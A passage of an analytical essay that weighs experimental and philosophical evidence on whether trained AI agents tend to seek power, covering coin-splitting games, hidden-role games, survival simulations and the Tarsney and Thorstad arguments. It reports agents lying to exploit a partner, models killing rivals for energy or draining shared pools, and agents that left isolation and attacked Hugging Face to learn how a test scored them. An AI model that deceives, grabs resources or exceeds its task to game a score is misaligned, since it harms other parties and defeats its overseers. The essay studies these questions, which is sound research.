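Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. When greedy agents played copies of themselves, they reported their hands honestly and then asked for every coin. Lying would have gained them little, since a greedy partner asks for everything whatever hand the other agent reports.

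GPT-OSS-120B did respond to what its partner wrote, and after about 50 training steps the Qwen agent began to exploit this. For example, when the agent held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the agent would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. The larger model accepted such statements. Under the game's rules, if a lie makes the partner give up its whole claim to the coins, the liar gains five more coins, worth 5 points, and the partner loses 50 points.

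The reward was for coins, so the lying was instrumental in the same sense as tagging in Gathering. A Gathering agent could fire its beam at random from its first steps, but a lie has to make sense to whoever reads it, and a language model can write one because of its pretraining. The pretraining that the sceptic expects to restrain a model therefore also gives it abilities that no gridworld agent had.

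The pair also comes closer to a dominance relationship than two greedy agents do, because one pressed its claim and the other yielded. However, GPT-OSS-120B could not learn from its losses, and it might have detected the lie with more reasoning. Its compliance may be common among current models. *SODE* (2026), an analysis of social behaviour in language-model agents, found that models trained to follow instructions often comply passively in ways that others can exploit.

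### Reciprocity from a different learning rule

Rachum and colleagues suggested that opponent-shaping algorithms might lead the agents in Chicken Coop to seek rank deliberately. Piche and colleagues applied one such algorithm, Advantage Alignment, to language models. The algorithm adds a term to the usual update. This term strengthens actions that also benefit the partner when the agent's recent rounds have gone better than expected, and weakens those actions when the rounds have gone worse.

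Most agents trained in this way learned to cooperate, to punish a greedy partner and to cooperate again once the partner did. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, and includes agents that ordinary GRPO had trained to maximise the pair's total reward:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
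| Total reward | Total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize the total reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took most of the coins from them. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

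In these games, an algorithm that takes the opponent's learning into account led mostly to reciprocity, not to a search for rank. But as the last row shows, Advantage Alignment agents took more than they gave when their partners had learned to maximise the total. Two of eight training runs also ended in greedy play.

All the agents in the table began as the same Qwen model. Whether it became greedy, generous or reciprocal depended on the reward and the learning rule. This counts against the middle claim if it says that competence alone leads to grabbing, but a version limited to the most common kind of training, in which each agent learns to increase its own reward, could still hold.

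### Influence in games with hidden roles

Players win social deduction games by changing what a group does, which is a more general kind of power than having coins. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In Avalon, players with hidden loyalties approve or reject teams for a series of missions. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on such games.

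In the simplest version, the trained player earned 1 point if its side won and nothing otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training and then fell to about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on dozens of statements and votes by several players, so it gives the algorithm little information about which statements and votes helped.

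Agents improved steadily in one Avalon role, the Assassin, who plays for the evil side and can still win an otherwise lost game by correctly naming Merlin at the end. Rewarded only for winning, the Assassin learned to write less. It often gave short replies of agreement during the missions and votes and focused on the final choice. It could have tried to steer the discussion, but staying quiet worked well enough. A reward for winning does not always lead an agent to seek influence, even in a game where players try to influence each other.

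Zhang and colleagues then rewarded influence directly. In one task, the trained agent had to get other players to vote against someone who was not a wolf. In the other, it wrote a message for or against a proposed team, and the other players voted once before reading the message and once after. The table shows how much the agents' success rates rose during training:

| Model | Redirecting votes | Swaying team approval |
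|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +21.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +10.6% |

These agents learned to do what they were rewarded for, like coffee robots that earn points for shoving, so the gains are not evidence about what agents seek by default.

In the last set of experiments, one model controlled every player on a side. It earned reward for identifying hidden roles, for moving votes in the direction it intended and for events such as voting out a wolf, but not for winning. Its win rate in nine-player Werewolf still rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Reading and influencing other players evidently helped it win, yet training on wins alone had not reliably produced strong play. The weak claim, that a means is valuable, can therefore hold even when the middle claim, that ordinary training finds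 it, does not. The comparison is imperfect because the agents trained on wins controlled only one player each, and a reward for voting out wolves is nearly a reward for winning.

Trying to influence other players without understanding them could even lower a model's win rate. Zhang and colleagues gave untrained models extra instructions in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games without the instructions, 12% when told only to plan its influence on others, and 34% when also told to keep track of who might be a wolf.

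The trained behaviour carried over to new opponents. The nine-player policy played a hundred games against each of nine models in the role of the wolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. But the rules and the policy's side stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it in another game. They also had evaluators rate complete games, and the ratings favoured the trained agents. These ratings deserve little weight, because the preprint describes the evaluators as human but refers to an evaluator's "model family". One of the preprint's training curves is also marked as a placeholder.

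*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York City in which 150 agents navigated to destinations and 100 others were assigned to divert them past billboards. Over ten rounds, the researchers tuned both groups on examples of good and bad behaviour. The share of navigators that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, but in every round at least 70.7% passed a billboard. Navigators refused more than 90% of the bad suggestions they received. Repetition may partly explain why so many still passed a billboard, since an agent that refuses 90% of suggestions has about a 72% chance of following at least one of twelve, if each decision is independent. The simulation shows how persistent persuasion can succeed against agents that usually resist. It has less bearing on emergent dominance, because the diverting agents were instructed to influence others.

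### From a learned skill to a wider disposition

A trained skill can extend beyond the exact task that earned reward. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned from rewards for single moves in a board game and then played complete games. The untrained model had forfeited 121 of its 160 games. The trained one forfeited none of 154, and 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal. This transfer occurred within one game and is not evidence of what the model would try to achieve elsewhere.

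Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its models learned to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks, they also misbehaved more widely. This finding bears on dominance only indirectly, because a coding model that cheats its tests takes nothing from a rival. Its developers also did not intend the cheating to earn reward, whereas an agent that asks for every coin is doing what its reward function was meant to measure. If a model's wider behaviour changes because it has learned to break rules, learning to win a permitted contest might not have the same effect.

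Unlike game agents, pretrained models start with knowledge of human norms. This knowledge might confine what a model learns in a contest to that contest, because the model can treat it as only a game. But it might also lead the model to connect the contest to bargaining, deception or control in general. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for completing a task could lead an agent to dominate a discussion or hide its uncertainty, but they did not test this, and their Assassin did the opposite.

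### Agents that attacked to learn their score

In July 2026, much more capable agents acted together while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, so that they could pass without solving the task as intended. Some agents assigned work to many others, though OpenAI had not given them that role.

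The agents were apparently seeking reward, pursuing a high score instead of the result it was supposed to measure. Their means were information about the scorer and access to other people's systems. These forms of power could help agents with many different tasks, which is why so many of them found the project worth joining. On this reading, the incident involved both reward-seeking and power-seeking, with power as a means to a high score. It fits Omohundro and Bostrom's account better than Pinker's picture of a machine that wants to dominate, since METR's findings can be explained without a drive for status.

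Seeking a high score doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they generally tended to help their peers. Some of them may have had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, but an agent seeking only to raise its own score still had no reason to volunteer.

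It is also unclear whether the agents valued access once it stopped helping. Their activity directed at Hugging Face fell after it had revealed little about the scorer, as one would expect if they sought access only as a means to an end. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which could account for much of the fall. To read the very long records, METR relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. It did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the incident cannot show whether contests, flawed rewards or something else taught the agents to act this way.

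### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Each of these sources supplies part of the evidence needed for the middle claim. Piche and colleagues trained language models on contests over resources, but report their behaviour only in those contests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought control outside a game, but too little about their training is public to trace the cause. No published study seems to have trained models on contests over resources and then examined them for power-seeking in unrelated tasks.

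Such a study would need three copies of one model. One would learn the coin game for its own reward and another for the pair's total, with the same prompts, rules and training time. The third would get no further training, because a pretrained model may already be inclined to take control or to avoid it. The researchers would then give every copy ordinary office tasks in which it could, for instance, widen its own permissions or lock another agent out of a shared account. The extra control would help the model finish only some of these tasks and would be useless in the rest.

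If the copy trained for its own reward took control more often than the other two, the greed it learned in the game would have spread to other tasks. Comparing the two kinds of task would then show whether the copy sought control as a means to an end or had come to prefer it generally. If all three copies behaved alike, and were competent enough to see what the permissions offered, the greed would have been limited to the game. Piche and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can already train the first two copies.

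## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below applies the three questions from the opening section to the main cases. "Trained here" means the agents learned in the same setting where researchers observed the behaviour.

| Case | Who or what set the goal | Trained here? | Did the goal reward the act itself? | Did a peaceful option pay as well? | Did the act appear outside training? | Claim it bears on |
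|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken Coop, where paired agents press or yield | Designers: points for winning | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested | Middle, slightly |
| Gathering, where agents can tag a rival | Designers: apples | Yes | No | Only when apples were plentiful | Not reported | Middle |
| The commons game, where agents guard territories | Designers: apples | Yes | No | Not for an agent acting alone | Not tested | Middle |
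| The campfire world, where agents swap food | Designers: a mixed diet | Yes | No | Yes, trade | Not tested | Middle |
| The maze with random goals, where an AI can trap a human | Random draws | No, researchers computed the best policies | Only by chance | Does not apply | Does not apply | Weak |
| Keys and Chests, where an agent hoards keys | Designers: opened chests | Yes | No | Yes, leaving the spare keys | Yes | Middle |
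| The survival simulation, where language models can kill for energy | Nobody, though the prompt hinted at survival | No | No | Not in the test without food | Yes, in some models | Middle |
| The city grid, which language models may not tap | Prompt: survive by maintaining power | No | Partly | Yes, when energy was plentiful | Yes, in most models | Middle |
| The common pool with a king | Prompt: payoffs, but no instruction | No | Yes | Yes, restraint paid more | Yes, in some models | Middle |
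| Trust-and-Split, where language models divide coins | Designers: the agent's own points | Yes | Greed yes, lying no | Not for an agent acting alone | Not tested | Middle |
| Werewolf and Avalon, where players sway a group | Designers: wins or influence | Yes | In some versions | Yes, for the quiet Assassin | Only against new opponents | Middle |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Apparently the test score | Not known | Apparently not | Not known | Yes, outside the task | Middle |

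Nearly all the cases bear on the middle claim, that ordinary training produces agents that tend to seek power. None tests the strong claim directly. Keys and Chests is the only case where the answers to all three questions are the ones most favourable to the middle claim, but no other agent in that game competed for the keys. The city grid is the next most favourable case because several models took far more energy than they needed, but their prompt had told them to maintain their "personal power".

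Among the trained agents, the payoffs predict the form of conflict better than the kind of agent does. In Chicken Coop, an agent does worse by fighting a hawk than by yielding to it, so one agent yields and a dominance relationship forms. In Trust-and-Split, greed earns slightly more reward even against a greedy partner, so both agents grab. Gathering often had the same payoff structure under scarcity. Its tiny networks therefore ended up in much the same conflict as the language models with billions of parameters in Trust-and-Split, while the small networks in Chicken Coop formed hierarchies. A game's settings can matter as much as its rules. Leibo and colleagues found that different settings could give Wolfpack the payoffs of Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, in which an agent defects only for fear that its partner will.

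The payoffs predict much less about how language models behave when they know a game only from a prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 played the same scenario, with two starving agents and the same amount of energy at stake, but only GPT-4o attacked.

### Tarsney's core of truth

Philosophers disagree about how much of the instrumental convergence thesis has been established. Tarsney defends a modest version. He models an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and reaches one of at least three outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes to the agent, weighted by probability. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

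To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines a "random agent" whose values come from a lottery of their own. This lottery must favour no outcome in advance and rule out no range of goals. It must also almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Power is then a convergent goal if a random agent tends to choose the more powerful of two positions. How strong the tendency is depends on what "more powerful" means:

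| Position A gives more power than position B because | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely A than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers everything B offers and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least as likely A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | More likely A than B |

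Staying in operation usually counts as power in the sense of the first row, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information also counts, at least in that it never narrows the range of available lotteries, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks his results also give some support to the claim that resource acquisition is instrumentally convergent, though this requires more idealised assumptions.

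Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two rankings rarely if ever apply to them. The two that allow relabelling cover more cases, but they too leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could always predict a random agent's choice, because different goals call for different kinds of power. His proof compares two positions, shown here with four outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out a single outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives expected utilities for two agents that value each outcome at either 0 or 1. Its last row adds absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty:

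| Position | Agent content with all outcomes but one | Agent content with only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Absolute power | 1 | 1 |

The two agents disagree about the first two positions, but neither ranks anything above absolute power. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, because expected utility changes only gradually as the range of lotteries shrinks.

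The same numbers roughly show how much risk an agent would accept. Suppose it can gamble for absolute power, and failure brings an outcome worth 0. An agent that can otherwise expect 0.5 would accept up to a 50% chance of failure. One that can expect 0.83 would accept about 17%, and one that can expect 1 would accept none. Tarsney accordingly makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides for the agent. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, like today's.

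Most of the experiments did not offer near-absolute power, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Tarsney's most predictive case. A tagged agent in Gathering came back, and the one armed agent in the commons game could hold only a patch. The king of the common pool came closest, since he could take as much as he liked. But Borah assigned that role, so the simulation measured how models used power, not whether they would seek it. Letting the agents bid for the role before the first round would show how much they were willing to give up for it.

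Tarsney's random agents most resemble those in Harris and Suo's maze, where goals were random. In the other cases, somebody chose the goal or wrote a prompt that suggested one, so a reader knows more about it than the theorems assume. Tarsney leaves open whether gaining power generally means taking it from others, but he gives an example where it doesn't. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way to anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. The agents in the maze did lose power to each other, but partly because their rewards depended on where the other one stood.

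### Thorstad's steps

Thorstad argues that support for the thesis tends to run out before it reaches the version that the argument from existential risk needs. He separates three claims:

1. *Goal Realization* holds that certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit* holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
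3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* holds that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

These correspond roughly to the weak, middle and strong claims. Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps between them. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may decline to pursue something useful, or may pursue it only moderately, as most people pursue money by working for a salary.

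One common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, with goals that people do not want, and that these agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighs this harm.

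He accepts that developers may reward the wrong thing and that learned goals may generalise badly. But he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects more capable systems to make such mistakes less often. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It rejected both ideas and gave sensible reasons.

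The simulations are a problem for this part of Thorstad's case, because what a model says can differ from what it does. GPT-4o-mini usually identified the sustainable strategy when Borah asked about it, but as king it emptied the pool in every run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. But the simulations support Thorstad's point about degree. Taking too much from a pool or a power grid does not show that a model would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve its goal.

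Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorem proves that keeping options open tends to be optimal, not that agents would want to disempower people. An agent could seek a better position in order to save the whales. Getting rid of people might even reduce its options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. In the campfire world, for example, an agent that drove off its trading partner would have nobody to swap food with.

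The next objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. With one shutdown state and three other end states, an agent with random rewards avoids shutdown three times in four. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains nine end states, then nine of the twelve end states are harmless, and by the same count the agent enters Dreamland three times in four.

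Thorstad presents this as a dilemma, not as a safety measure to rely on. If the agent goes to Dreamland, designers have a simple fix. If it recognizes that all nine places amount to being switched off, counting states does not predict its choices and so no longer supports the original argument about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is to swapping rewards between states, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but makes him no more likely to commit one. Brown and Young's mazes support him, since agents' preferences among new objects followed from what they had learned to approach. But predictable preferences can still be bad, as the hoarded keys show.

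In the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds an objection, the "wise fool problem", that also applies to the gridworlds. He argues that theorists imagine an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but model it with methods too simple to describe how people think. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in Gathering, writing that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", not through deliberation. Perolat and colleagues noted that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials, as people do when they share a resource.

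The 2024 paper also criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The gridworlds have the opposite weakness, because their designers chose the prize, the weapon and the scarcity. Neither approach shows what agents are likely to do after developers have tried to make a safe and useful product. The prompted language models are better evidence of this, because their developers were trying to make such a product.

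Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is incomplete, which does not make such behaviour unlikely, and Tarsney does not defend the whole case either. They do differ on how much evidence is needed to justify concern or a policy response, and more gridworld experiments would not settle that. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about, whereas Thorstad wants the evidence to be as strong as the policy response it supports.

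### How far one result should move a reader

A result supports the middle claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 30% confident in the claim, and that an experiment has a 95% chance of producing aggression if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Of 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 300. Aggression appears in 285 of those and in 630 of the other 700. The claim is therefore true in 285 of the 915 cases with aggression, or about 31%, so seeing aggression barely raises the reader's confidence.

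| Invented result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fight over scarce apples with a weapon they were given | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Agents use an unfamiliar lever to exclude rivals, but only where this helps | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Competent agents learn what the lever does and ignore it | 20% | 60% | 13% |

Gathering under scarcity resembles the first row. The designers made tagging profitable and included it among the eight actions, so even a reader who rejects the middle claim should expect a competent learner to discover it. The result is much stronger evidence against the view that aggression requires an evolved drive than it is for the middle claim, because someone who holds that view should have expected the agents not to fight.

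A result can also be nearly certain whatever the agents are like, because it is described too loosely. Masumori and Ikegami report that all eight language models behaved in survival-oriented ways, but they count models that put their own preservation first, gave up resources for the group, or reproduced at their own expense. Almost any sensible behaviour in a world where agents need energy would fit one of these descriptions. Their attack rates are more useful because it is clear whether a model killed its neighbour.

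### Similar gridworlds are not independent witnesses

Two independent results like the one in the second row would raise the reader's belief from 30% to about 79%. If the second experiment only repeats the first on a new map, belief should stay close to 56%, because anything that made the first result misleading would probably affect the second too.

Gathering and the commons game are closely related, and Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi and Thore Graepel worked on both. Both used deep Q-learning with two hidden layers of 32 units, the same eight actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and the same gradual reduction in random moves. If this combination makes agents unusually ready to fire, it would do so in both games. The choice of algorithm can matter, since PPO agents in the commons game never reached the phase in which tagging restored the stock. The commons game still adds to the evidence, because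 its apples can run out and its agents can hold territory. But the two papers are better evidence about this kind of learner than about learners in general.

Chicken Coop is more independent. Rachum and colleagues were a different team and used a different algorithm and a game without space or apples, although they modelled their measure of aggressiveness on the Gathering paper's and thanked Leibo for advice. Their 300 populations make it very unlikely that the hierarchies were a fluke. But they say they deliberately used a single learning regime, so their results can't show whether another algorithm would produce the same hierarchies.

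The language-model studies also overlap in their models and training data. GPT-4o-mini played in the survival simulation, the city grid and the common pool, and every model in the three studies learned from human writing. If that writing contains many stories of desperate people seizing what they need, those stories could explain similar behavior in all three simulations of scarcity. Differences between the studies' results are easier to trust, because a shared habit of seizing resources would not explain why GPT-4o killed for energy in one study and conserved the pool in another.

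### Peace, submission and satisfaction

The clearest apparent evidence against the middle claim comes from Gathering, where even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. This is strong evidence against a drive to seek power for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against instrumental power-seeking, because an agent rewarded only for apples gains little by attacking when apples are plentiful. The result does narrow the claim. If agents seek power only where control increases their reward, then how often they do so "by default" depends on how common those situations are.

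Whether agents stayed peaceful also depended on how secure the supply was. In the commons game, where a full patch could soon be empty, agents eventually tagged each other even when resources were relatively plentiful.

The Chicken Coop agents that learned to yield are evidence against a fixed urge to dominate. They are weaker evidence against the middle claim, because an agent that seeks power as a means would also yield when it would lose more than it gained by resisting. The evidence against the middle claim would be stronger if agents kept yielding after resistance had come to have little downside.

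The GPT-4.1-mini agents that settled down once they had plenty of energy are a poor test for a similar reason, since more energy would have brought them nothing. By contrast, the o4-mini agents in the city grid collected far more than they needed. A fair test would give agents a goal that extra resources always advance a little and check whether they stop at "enough".

Training can also fail to find a useful means. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for winning in six games of hidden roles, and most showed no lasting improvement. In a murder-mystery game called Deception, the average reward rose to about 0.75 and then fell back to about 0.50. Power over other players would have helped these models win, but the training did not reliably teach them to gain it. This is evidence against the claim for training with so little feedback, but weaker evidence against it for methods that work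 better.

The most telling observation on this side may be that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never killed in the survival simulation. Killing was an option that would have doubled the time they could last, and both models were probably competent enough to see this. But developers train such models to behave acceptably, and Omohundro predicted his drives only where nobody counteracts them. If that training counts as "ordinary training", the models' restraint is evidence against the middle claim. If it counts as an added safeguard, their restraint shows that a safeguard can hold in a simple game, which is closer to what LeCun argued in 2019.
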